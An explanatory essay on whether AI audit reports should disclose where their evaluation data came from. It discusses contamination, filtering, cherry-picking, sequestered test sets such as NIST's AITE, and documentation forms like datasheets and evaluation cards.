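# Should AI audit reports disclose where their evaluation data came from?

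## What evaluation data is and how it shapes an audit result

An AI audit is a formal assessment of an AI system against stated criteria. It produces a report that others, such as regulators, customers or insurers, rely on. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policies. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general international guidance on auditing, covers all three sources and classifies audits by who conducts them: the organisation itself (first party), a customer or other interested outsider (second party), or a certifier or regulator (third party).

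The auditee is the organisation whose system is being assessed. With AI systems, the auditee often does much of the auditing too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the actors involved were neither external nor independent. Some writers would not call this an audit, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes independence part of the definition. In practice, people use the word for assessments with or without independence.

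*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formal process and an evaluation as a procedure within it, such as running a benchmark (a reusable set of test questions with a scoring rule). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. In that paper, an audit has the further purpose of assuring others that claims are accurate or that the auditee meets a standard.

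Evaluation inputs are the prompts, questions, tasks, cases or records that evaluators use to test a system, along with their reference answers. A provenance record is a written account of where those inputs came from, who generated, filtered or altered them, and when. Datasheets and evaluation cards, which are structured forms for describing data and tests, have fields for parts of this record, and some legal duties relate to it. Whether an audit report should include a provenance record depends first on how much the history of the inputs can change the result.

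### From candidate items to a score

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few test suites published with figures for every stage of their creation. It tests language models on knowledge of Taiwan. One part consists of 255,854 multiple-choice questions from fifteen years of national examinations. A language model drafted the other part, 1,696 questions about everyday life.

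Evaluators first have to decide where candidate test items will come from. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 43.3% contained items people had written for the benchmark, 42.6% reused older benchmarks, 38.2% drew on exams and other existing material, and 31.2% included items from a language model. Only about a third used a single source. Each source affects the score differently. For example, the same review notes that calculator-free mathematics exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict performance on larger numbers. User logs supply real phrasing but very few of the high-risk queries that a safety auditor most wants to see. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of safety filters for Czech-language patient queries at one oncology centre, had so few real high-risk queries that about 97% of one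 high-risk category was synthetic. Evaluators commonly mix sources to address these problems. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that combines real prompts for their messy wording, expert-written prompts for situations users rarely raise, and synthetic prompts to fill the gaps. The overall score is then an average over whatever mix the evaluators chose.

When a language model writes the test items, its patterns carry over into them. The model that drafted the everyday-Taiwan questions put the correct answer in option A 84% of the time, so a system that always chose A would have scored about 84% without any relevant knowledge. After Huang and colleagues shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.9%, which is chance level. They also flag the drafting model's own score, since it has an advantage on questions it wrote. The instructions given to the generating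 model matter too. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) used a model to write 40 candidate requests in each of four areas, including eating disorders and substance use, and kept 20 per area. The template made every request combine distress, an unhealthy strategy and an appeal for support or help in carrying it out. A safety score on those 80 requests therefore describes how systems handle open appeals of that kind, and is much weaker evidence of how they respond to a user who only hints at a problem.

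Filtering usually removes far more data than it keeps. *RealClawBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, began with 450,766 raw calls from real developer sessions and ended with 281 items. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of the values that models express, went from about 1.1 million queries to 104. Some of this reduction is harmless, since many of the raw calls belonged to the same session, but "based on real user data" gives little information about the items that remain. *RealClawBench* drew its candidates before the final quality screen so that the screen would not change the mix of tasks, though a last review still dropped about a third of the 414 candidates.

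Filtering the questions in a test can change a model's score considerably. For the everyday-Taiwan set, Huang and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven chosen models had got wrong. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on the 2,665 questions before the filter and 59.0% on the 1,696 after it. The order of the models hardly changed, so the filter had little effect on their ranking. But an auditor usually has to say whether a system clears a fixed bar, and a change in score can alter that result. This filter made the test harder, but an auditee could as easily remove the hard items and raise the score. Even filtering done in good faith can miss faulty questions. After a first pass had removed 6,113 exam questions that depended on a missing figure, a second reading of every subject led to the withdrawal of 2,180 more.

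Evaluation data also includes labels, which are the reference answers or the verdicts on what counts as acceptable. Exam questions come with official answer keys, which agreed 99.91% of the time across 31,312 groups of repeated questions. Other labels are less reliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses the pattern of many models' answers to find suspicious items, flagged 6 of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, even though two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it was included. If all six labels are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 96%. Safety tests seldom have an answer key, so somebody has to judge. In an early version of their pipeline, Huang and colleagues accepted a question only when three judges agreed. Two of the judges approved 99%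 and 92% of the questions, and the third approved 36%, so the third judge in effect decided which questions were accepted.

Evaluators often run only a sample of the items, and the sampling rule determines how much each subject counts toward the score. Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.19% on the full exam set. The public leaderboard uses at most 150 questions per subject, which gives small legal subjects the same weight as large medical ones, and the same model's answers average 80.1% on that mix. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know the sampling rule cannot tell which weighting a reported score uses.

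Evaluators then choose the prompt wording, model version, settings and number of attempts for the test. The first prompt for the Taiwan suite illustrated the answer format with a Chinese ordinal character in place of a letter. One large model copied the example and came last with 58.2%, because the scoring program could not read answers in Chinese ordinals. With a reworded prompt, the same model scored 83.9% and came first. Another model lost only 17 of 60,389 responses to the same flaw. Evaluators who repeatedly revise a prompt also risk fitting it to the items used for the final result. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network on AI measurement, tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another.

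Scoring can change a result even more. On one civics subject, Huang and colleagues got 20.8% when a program searched free text for an option letter, and 93.9% when they told the model to put its answer in a marked box. That comparison changed the prompt as well as the scoring. In another, which scored the same responses two ways, a small Taiwanese model got 16.5% on the exam sample when only boxed answers counted, and 47.9% when a program also searched the rest of the text.

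The largest changes in this suite's results therefore came from how the tests were run and scored, which a history of the data alone would not cover. The sizes of these changes are specific to multiple-choice questions and will not carry over to a safety test graded by a judge, but the same choices about running and scoring arise in any evaluation.

### Contamination, cherry-picking and the deployment gap

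Contamination is a system's exposure to test items or their answers, either in training or during the test. It makes the system's score misleading, because the system may recall an answer it could not have worked out. The risk is highest for items from public benchmarks and published exams.

Cherry-picking means choosing which inputs, tests, runs or model versions to report based on their results. It can occur even when every reported number is accurate. It differs from ordinary filtering in the reason for the choice, which readers can seldom infer from the finished test set.

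The deployment gap is the difference between test conditions and the conditions in which people use the system. Users may write more briefly than the test writers, ask about other things, or carry on a conversation where the test had single questions. Because of this gap, a score can be a poor measure of how the system performs in use even when it is free of contamination and cherry-picking.

### An invented example

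In an invented example, an auditor reports that an assistant answered safely on 480 of 500 requests, or 96%. The auditee supplied the requests after filtering them from 2,000 candidates. Treating the requests as a simple random sample gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion) of about 94% to 97%, which makes the result look both good and precise.

Now suppose the auditor adds where the 500 came from and splits the results by source.

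| Source of the requests | Requests | Safe answers | Share safe | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote them | 350 | 340 | 97.1% | 95% to 98% |
| An old public benchmark | 140 | 134 | 95.7% | 91% to 98% |
| Real users | 10 | 6 | 60.0% | 31% to 83% |
| All | 500 | 480 | 96.0% | 94% to 97% |

The part most like deployment has the worst score and by far the fewest items. For a share *p* of *n* items, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

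(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, that comes to (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Ten requests are too few to establish that the assistant fails real users 40% of the time. But if they are a fair sample, even the top of the range is well below 96%.

The overall score could hardly have revealed poor performance on real requests, the behaviour that matters most to users, because the ten real requests made up only 2% of the test. The assistant would have scored 94.8% if it had failed all ten and 96.8% if it had passed them all, a difference of two percentage points.

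A reader could not learn any of this from the headline result or its interval. A reader who had all 500 requests might guess from the wording which ones real people wrote, but would not know about the 1,500 discarded candidates. The filter may have removed duplicates, or it may have removed several hundred real requests as "unclear" and missed these ten. Only the history of the data would show which happened. That history also has to be linked to the results. A bare list of sources would reveal the 2%, but the auditor would still need to know the source of each item to find the 60%.

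In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested the search component of a university chatbot, counting a success when the right page appeared among the first five results. Three configurations succeeded on 82% to 90% of 1,851 model-written questions, but on only 53% to 55% of real questions from students. Returning the five most requested pages for every student question would have scored 54.5%. The students' questions were also shorter, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7 for the model-written ones. Of the 322 real questions, 157 were excluded from scoring because no single static page answered them. An audit report that gave only the score on model-written questions would have been accurate, but it would have overstated how well the search worked for students. The evidence comes from one faculty and a survey of 89 students, so the size of the gap is particular to that chatbot.

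### Evaluation data and training data

"Data provenance" more often refers to data other than evaluation data. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) defines it as documentation of a dataset's origin, transformation, ownership, access and use, and applies the term to the data that AI systems learn from and analyse. Most disclosure laws also focus on training data. People ask about training data to find out whether the developer had the right to use it, whether somebody tampered with it, and whom it leaves out, whereas they ask about evaluation data to find out what a score means. If a developer fully documents its training data but discloses nothing about its evaluation data, a reader of the audit report still can't tell what the 96% means.

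Contamination is an overlap between a system's training data and its test items. To rule it out, an auditor needs to know when the test items became available and to whom, and what the developer trained on and up to what date.

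## Three positions on disclosure

An auditor needs the history of the test items to rule out contamination, and a reader needs it to know what a safety score of 96% covers. People who accept both points still disagree about who should receive that history. Some want auditors to publish the provenance record in the audit report. Others would give the full record to the auditor and the regulator, and a summary to everybody else. A third group trusts records less and would have an independent body hold the test data and run the tests. Few writers hold one of these views without qualification, and several accept parts of another.

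### Publishing the record

Staufer and colleagues argue that developers want favourable audits and have reason to influence what the reports contain, so even a technically sound evaluation can be "actively misleading if reported on selectively or obscurely". They propose the audit card, a structured account that auditors can add to an existing report. Auditors use it to state who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

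The card has no separate heading for the history of the test data. Limits on sampling go under "limitations", and Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to the specialist literature for details of benchmarks. They also do not specify who auditors should share a card with. Their argument about selective reporting applies equally to provenance, but they do not call for a public provenance record.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) want far more information made public. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, they call on researchers and companies to release a system's result on every test item, along with the item's label and any features annotators recorded. One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the testers had used only light-skinned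 faces, the score would have risen sharply with no change in the program.

In another of their examples, an image classifier seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but turned out to rely on backgrounds and on watermarks that named where the pictures came from. Its overall score did not reveal this.

Without item-level results, outsiders have to trust a score or pay to run the test again. Burnell made this point about ChatGPT to a reporter for VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*. ChatGPT's makers had reported a bar exam score in the 90th percentile without listing the questions it got wrong, so a law firm could not tell whether those questions covered its own kind of work. Burnell and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, who found that 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. That figure is old and comes from academic papers, so it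 is weak evidence about audits today.

Item-level results and a provenance record overlap, but neither can replace the other. In the hypothetical audit of 500 requests, item-level results alone would not show which requests came from real users or what the filter had removed.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini make a similar demand in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), based on their study of auditors. They found that the public can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has been audited, and that such claims may make bias and harm worse. They recommend compulsory independent audits against defined standards, with mandated disclosure of "key components of audit findings for peer review". The phrase "key components" could cover the history of the test data, but it is not specific enough to be sure. Costanza-Chock later told Marketplace in an interview for *Algorithms can be biased.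 Could auditors lend a hand?* that it was "extremely difficult to tell" whether audits were working, because so few details were public.

The argument for a fixed format comes from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) says that "non-standard disclosure at the discloser's discretion is less useful" for accountability than regular, standard disclosure. NTIA compared the documents Meta released with two generations of its Llama models. For the first, Meta broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from GitHub. For the second, it mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". A reader of the second document cannot tell whether Meta lacked the breakdown or chose to withhold it. The example concerns training data, but an auditee could also give a full breakdown of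 its test data in a good year and only a vague phrase in a bad one. A form with a fixed field for sources would at least let readers see that the information was missing.

Academic norms alone will not produce such a form. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the *Science* article with Burnell, noted in Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that much AI development now happens in industry, where changes to publication practice have limited reach. Mitchell raised the possibility of regulatory approval like that for medical products.

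The most serious objection to publication is that it can ruin the test, because items that anyone can read tend to end up in later training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the site of Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that developers can also use released items to generate similar ones and train on those. It concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test set to reduce the risk substantially.

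That is a strong objection to publishing the items, but it applies much less to publishing their history. An auditor can report that a language model wrote 350 requests, that 140 came from an old benchmark, and that a filter removed 1,500 candidates for stated reasons, without publishing any of the requests. The main exception is the prompt given to the generating model. If an auditor publishes it in full, a developer can run it again and train on thousands of near-copies of the requests. A public provenance record would have to describe the prompt in general terms.

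The other difficulty is the work involved, and whether enough people would read the record to justify it. Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting takes time, which auditors often have little of, and that small organisations would find it hardest. Two of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers, short of time and technical background, often read evaluation reports only at a high level. At present the reports mostly serve other evaluators. Publication could still help policymakers indirectly, if specialists read the record and draw attention to problems. But the way reports are read now suggests that a regulator, a customer and a researcher need different documents.

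### The full record for a few, a summary for everyone

The Canadian guidance is the most detailed statement of this view. ISED says "the default posture should be to maximize transparency", in proportion to the system's risk and potential impact. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the system's version and settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. For the dataset, they should state whether it is public or private, what questions, tasks and languages it contains, and its date. The date matters because the right answers to some questions change, such as who the prime minister of Canada is.

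The institute then distinguishes three audiences. The general public gets enough information to understand the results, but nothing that would aid misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings so that they can fix any weaknesses.

It also names three kinds of material that evaluators may have to withhold. Each calls for somewhat different treatment.

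- **Hazardous content.** A test of knowledge about biological weapons or cyberattacks may contain exactly the answers that an attacker wants. The evaluator should keep the items back but still "share how the dataset was created and validated", with metadata and perhaps some synthetic examples.
- **Findings from adversarial testing.** A full account of how testers got round a system's safeguards would serve as instructions for others. Evaluators can send it securely to the developer or a government body, and give the public a general description that does not let readers infer the technique.
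- **Items at risk of contamination.** Evaluators should keep part of a benchmark private. The score on the private part is then a control: if a system does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason. The institute thinks impartial third parties are well placed to hold such data.

The first of these is the most relevant to provenance. The institute wants evaluators to share how items were made and checked even when the items are too dangerous to show, so the need to keep items secret does not by itself justify withholding their history.

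Different audiences need different kinds of information, so they cannot be ranked from least to most access. A developer should see every weakness the auditor found, but it is also the party that most needs to be kept from seeing test items that could end up in training data. A government body might receive both the findings and the items. In many AI audits, it is too late to withhold the items by the time the report is written, because the auditee supplied the test data.

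Trade secrecy also favours a limited audience. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) includes test results among the records that developers should keep, and NTIA accepts that intellectual property rights may protect such documentation. An auditee's filtering rules, or the prompts it used to generate data, could be useful to a competitor. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which companies already use for proprietary information when they go public. Redaction has an advantage over omission because readers can see that something is missing.

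The other interest is the privacy of people whose messages or images become test data. Burnell and colleagues, who want almost everything published, make an exception for it. Privacy can also change the test itself. It restricted what the footage could show in an earlier NIST project on public-safety video, according to Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021). Footage made under such a restriction may differ from what a real camera records, so a provenance record should mention the restriction.

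Privacy and trade secrecy both justify withholding less than an auditee might claim. Privacy is a good reason not to print what ten users wrote to an assistant about their health, but hardly a reason to hide that only ten of the 500 requests came from users. Trade secrecy may cover the wording of a filter, but it less clearly covers the number of items the filter removed.

NTIA also favours layers, with sensitive information going only to trusted groups and each disclosure available at several levels of detail. Unlike the Canadian guidance, it addresses retention, since a regulator can inspect a full record years later only if the auditee kept it. NTIA would have developers keep documentation while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years to NTIA, and a group of music associations suggested at least seven.

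The objection to all this is that the public has to trust people it cannot watch. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of what AI auditing can learn from other kinds of audit, points to auditors whom auditees selected, paid or employed, and to auditees that used nondisclosure agreements to hide findings. AI auditors are in a weak position to resist because, as Staufer and colleagues' interviewees noted, outside auditors get access to proprietary models only if the developer agrees. An auditor who objects to how the auditee chose its test data may not be invited back, and a nondisclosure agreement would keep anyone else from learning of the objection.

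Supporters of limited disclosure can answer that the regulator checks the auditor. A regulator that holds the full record can check the public summary against it and penalise a misleading summary, so the public need not see the record. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a regulator with a legal right to the record and staff who can read it. Where no regulator has that right, "full disclosure to the auditor and regulator" amounts to disclosure only to the auditor, which is a contractor of the organisation it audits.

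Much also depends on what the summary includes. In the invented audit, the summary could accurately describe the requests as "a mix of synthetic, public and real prompts" and still leave the reader with the same misleading 96%. Adding the number of requests and the score for each source would correct that impression without exposing any more of the users' messages or the auditee's filter. The Canadian institute wants datasets described in as much detail as safety allows, which favours the fuller summary, but its list of minimum contents does not include results by source.

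### Controlling the test data

Both of the previous views assume that a written record is worth having. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, gave a reason to doubt this in her 2003 article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. US law reduces or removes a company's liability for misconduct if the company can show it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may serve largely as window-dressing.

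Krawiec argues that the outward signs of an effective programme are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether a programme works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a convincing programme, carry on as before and face a lighter penalty. Honest companies have to buy the same expensive programmes, because without one they would face harsh penalties whenever an employee broke the law. The result is too little deterrence and a lot of wasted money.

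The argument also applies to provenance records if they too are easy to write and hard to check. A record's value comes almost entirely from how hard it is to fake. Suppose that 80 of 100 auditees chose their test data honestly and can all produce a clean provenance record. If the other 20 can all produce one too, the record is useless to a reader, because the chance that an auditee with a clean record was honest is still 80%. If only ten of the 20 can, the chance rises to 80 in 90, or 89%. If checks stop all but two, it rises to 80 in 82, or 98%.

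The comparison has limits. Krawiec was writing about compliance programmes more than twenty years ago, and did not think them worthless. Krawiec grants that most managers probably want to obey the law and may use the programmes to do so. A compliance programme is also vaguer than a provenance record. Someone with the evaluation items can test the claim that "140 of these items come from a public benchmark", but a statement like "We foster a culture of integrity" is nearly impossible to disprove.

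Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a different doubt in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They question whether seeing a computational system is enough to understand and govern it, and they set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. On this view, even an honest provenance record might change nothing. A customer could read that a language model wrote 70% of the requests but not know how much to discount the score, or have no other supplier to turn to.

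Staufer and colleagues cite both works to support more reporting. They read them as showing that companies try to game audits and that partial disclosure can mislead, so they conclude that auditors should disclose the context properly. A reader who draws the opposite conclusion from the same works would rather not let the auditee control the test data.

In 2026 the US standards agency NIST began to build a system of that kind, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It uses sequestered test sets, which an independent party holds and never shows to the developers. Outside organisations can take part in one of two ways, according to the road map NIST (2026) published on 24 July. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it performs on the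 growing collection of tests and how it compares with rival models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

Taking part in NIST's programme is voluntary. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. That lets an organisation contribute data it could never publish. The programme started with three tests, on quantum devices, human genomes and public-safety video, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and hopes it will eventually include hundreds of tests.

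This directly addresses contamination, because a model cannot have memorised items that its developer never had, and nobody has to reconstruct who saw which items and when. The programme also makes some cherry-picking harder. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, results for every submitted system go online with the name of the organisation behind it, so a developer cannot hide a bad score. NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation Participation Agreement* (2024) similarly barred anonymous participation in an earlier programme for voice recognition. A developer can still choose which model to submit, or submit none.

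AITE does little about the deployment gap. NIST warns against expecting scores on its few tests to match performance on new data and tasks, and it does not endorse the products it tests. A hospital that wants to know how an assistant performs with its own patients would need test data from similar patients, and no sequestered set exists for most such uses.

The deeper objection is that a sequestered set has an origin too. Somebody collected and selected the items and decided on the right answers, and withholding the data makes these choices harder for outsiders to examine. NIST evidently accepts this, because it publishes a specification for each test: *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) and *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026). Each specification contains, in effect, a short provenance record.

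| Test | Trials | Source of the correct answers | Check on the answers | Stated facts about the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | A custom algorithm applied to experimental images | Four experts independently inspected all the labelled diagrams | None |
| Human genome | 10,000 | DNA sequences assembled with several technologies, confirmed by experts | An expert spot-checked the data | NIST chose difficult regions of the genome |
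| Public safety | 3,000 | People who watched and annotated the videos | None stated | Scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance |

These few entries affect how a reader should interpret the scores. The genome score measures performance on difficult regions, which NIST chose because most of a genome contains no variants to check. The public-safety score is based on staged events, which may look different from real ones. NIST also does not report how often its annotators agreed on what counted as an event.

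The first published results show more clearly why such a record is needed. At launch NIST had scores from one model, listed as "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the model's average error rate on the genome test as 56%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 57%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and so would answering "correct" every time. On the quantum test, the model had to give probabilities for three possible states, and its mean squared error was 0.27, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.30. Giving each state a probability of one third would result in an error of at most 2/9, or about 0.22, because the error for correct probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ would be (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² − 1/3)/3.

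So the model did worse than an uninformed guess on two of the three tests. It may have misread the images or misinterpreted the prompt, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. Sequestration rules out contamination as the cause of a high score, but it doesn't help explain a puzzling low one. To explain a low score, readers need to know how NIST produced the reference answers and worded the prompts.

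Even here, the published accounts differ slightly, and only someone who reads both would notice. On the results page, NIST calls the correct answers for the quantum test "expert-labeled". According to the specification, an algorithm produced the answers and experts then confirmed that they agreed with them. The difference could matter because experts who check a proposed answer may let through mistakes that they would not have made on their own.

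Supporters of controlled testing can fairly reply that the record for a sequestered set can be short. Readers can also trust it more than an auditee's account of its own test, because the body that writes it has no stake in any model's score. But AITE's data is to come increasingly from outside providers, and NIST will have to rely partly on what they tell it. NIST cannot tell from the files alone whether a provider once shared a copy with a developer or dropped items that were awkward to label. Controlled testing reduces how much readers have to take on trust, and what remains is trust in the provider and the host rather than in the auditee.

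### The facts they disagree about

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how to weigh trade secrets against the public's interest in knowing, but most of it depends on four questions of fact.

One question is whether auditees voluntarily disclose where their evaluation data came from. If they do, a mandate adds a burden for little gain. But Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 20 evaluation reports they read left out crucial context, which suggests that auditees often don't.

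Another question is whether organisations obey a mandate once it exists. Supporters of publication mostly assume they do. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software is the obvious test, and researchers who interviewed auditors for the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that it had "resoundingly failed". If companies can easily evade such laws, the case for controlled testing is stronger, because that testing does not rely on the auditee to describe anything.

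Even an honest and complete record might reveal contamination more reliably than cherry-picking, or the reverse. If readers could learn little from it about any of the three problems, Ananny and Crawford's doubt would apply fully, and the argument over who should receive the record would hardly matter.

The last question is whether anyone can catch a false record by inspecting the items, comparing the record with other evidence or running cryptographic checks. In the invented calculation, this determines whether a clean record leaves the reader's confidence at 80% or raises it to 98%. It also affects who should hold the record. If outsiders can catch a false record from the published parts alone, publication is the cheapest safeguard, but if a check requires the items themselves, only an auditor, a regulator or a body like NIST can do it.

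## What datasheets and evaluation cards ask, and how much is filled in

Since 2018, researchers have published a series of forms for describing datasets and tests. An auditee can use one to disclose where its test data came from, but doing so is voluntary. If the forms include the right questions and people answer them, a mandate would add little.

### Datasheets

The best-known form is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every machine-learning dataset should have one, whether it is used for training or testing. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

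A datasheet's questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Composition, collection and preprocessing cover most of what a reader of an audit would want to know.

In the composition section, creators state whether the dataset is complete or a sample from a larger set. If it is a sample, they describe the larger set and how they checked that the sample represents it. If the sample is not representative, they explain why. One suggested reason is that items were withheld.

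In the collection section of a datasheet, dataset creators say whether they acquired each item by direct observation, from what people reported, or by inference from other data. They also give the collection dates, the date of first publication, the sampling strategy, who collected the data, and what those people were paid. In the preprocessing section, they describe any cleaning and labelling, including any items they removed. They also say whether they kept the raw data and whether others can get the software that processed it.

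For the invented audit of 500 requests, full answers would reveal the 2,000 candidates, the filter, and whether the 1,500 rejected requests still exist.

The datasheet form has gaps when used for an AI audit today. It has no question about which language model wrote an item or what prompt was used. The closest question is about inferred data, with a model's guess at somebody's age as an example. The form also has no question about contamination, although the date of first publication is a useful clue.

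Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to help creators reflect on their choices and users pick suitable data. They also write that a datasheet is not intended for tracking data provenance or versions, and that it does not prove what a dataset contains. An auditor can use the questions for a provenance record, but the answers are the creator's unverified claims.

Creators are supposed to read a datasheet's questions before they collect any data and answer them as they go. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, shows why the timing matters. Experts were to complete it for datasets they had not created. Because they would rarely know the answers, it drops the questions on who collected the data and when, and every question on cleaning and labelling. Experts are only invited to add whatever they know.

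An outside auditor who receives 500 finished requests is in the same position. The auditor can read and count them, but only the auditee knows what the filter removed. If the auditor completed the form at the end of the audit, the most informative fields would be blank unless the auditee had kept notes from the start.

Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid answering a separate section on legal and ethical matters in an early draft, so Gebru and colleagues spread its questions through the rest of the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions about facts. Questions about whether difficult test items were removed are similarly awkward for an auditee, which can leave them blank on a voluntary form.

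### Forms for tests

A datasheet describes a dataset, but a test also has prompts, settings and a scoring rule. Several groups have published forms that cover the whole test or the audit it is part of.

BenchmarkCards, which Sokol and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe a benchmark independently of any model's score on it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that a language model fills in from published documents. Its data section has four fields, for source, size, format and annotation. The source field must contain "data origins, collection methods, and any preprocessing steps applied". This field is free text, so a single vague sentence can fill it, even though it covers what takes up much of three sections in a datasheet.

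Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, offer more structure. Their form has 27 questions under five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Under structure, they distinguish seven sources of test inputs:

- existing datasets
- new datasets made for the test
- proprietary data
- synthetic data
- contributions from a crowd of non-experts
- items written by experts
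- data from real use

They classify the reference answers in a similar way, and note the typical weakness of each source. Existing datasets may already be in a model's training data, for example, and reference answers from a model can make the test circular. They also distinguish fixed test sets from ones that evaluators refresh, and public sets from hidden ones. They list contamination under alignment, their heading for reliability and validity.

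This is the only one of these forms with a separate category for synthetic data. But it doesn't record how much data came from each category, so the auditee in the invented example would name the same three categories whether 10 or 490 of the 500 requests had come from real users.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue that current reporting has problems with reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and they propose a preliminary format for concise summaries. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate proposals, although Dhar worked on both.

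STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents developers publish about their models. Evaluators can rarely publish the questions in these tests, so readers depend more than usual on how the questions are described.

The audit card, the form designed for audits, has the least on test data. On method, its checklist covers the general approach, the main parts of the design and the meaning of the scores. For the details of benchmarks, Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to other literature, which includes a separate list of 46 good practices. An auditor could answer every question on the card without saying where the test items came from. One question is relevant to contamination, since auditors have to state whether they had access to the system's training data.

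Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems, extracted 730 recommendations, and arranged them into a checklist that follows an evaluation from design to publication. It covers test data more fully than the other forms. Evaluators explain how they generated or selected the test items, what rules they used to include or exclude them, where the items came from, and what the known gaps in coverage are. They also describe any checks on whether a model had already seen the items or close variants of them, and they state the rules for any revisions made after a trial run.

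The working version of Evaluation Cards, a public website, leaves out most of this. EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* explains that the site combines benchmark descriptions with published scores and runs no tests of its own. Reuel and colleagues kept 28 fields. They left out items that evaluators seldom publish, because a form with fields that nobody can fill would repeat the failure of earlier ones. A single free-text box, taken from BenchmarkCards, covers the origin of the data. Contamination appears only in free text about limitations, which does not count towards a benchmark's completeness score. Reuel and colleagues call a proper contamination field the most consequential extension they could make in the near term.

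The table compares the forms on the four topics a provenance record has to cover. It leaves out EvalCards because its format is preliminary, and STREAM because it covers only one domain.

| Form | Sourcing | Generation by a model | Filtering | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets (Gebru and colleagues) | Yes, in detail | Only as inferred data | Yes, including removed items | No, but has the date of first publication |
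| BenchmarkCards, as Reuel and colleagues use them | One free-text box | Same box | Same box | Free text under limitations |
| Eval Factsheets (Bordes and colleagues) | Yes, by type | Yes, as a type | No category for it under structure | Yes |
| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | No | No | No | Only whether auditors had access to training data |
| Evaluation Cards, full checklist (Reuel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
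| Evaluation Cards, public website (Reuel and colleagues) | One free-text box | Same box | Same box | Free text, not counted |

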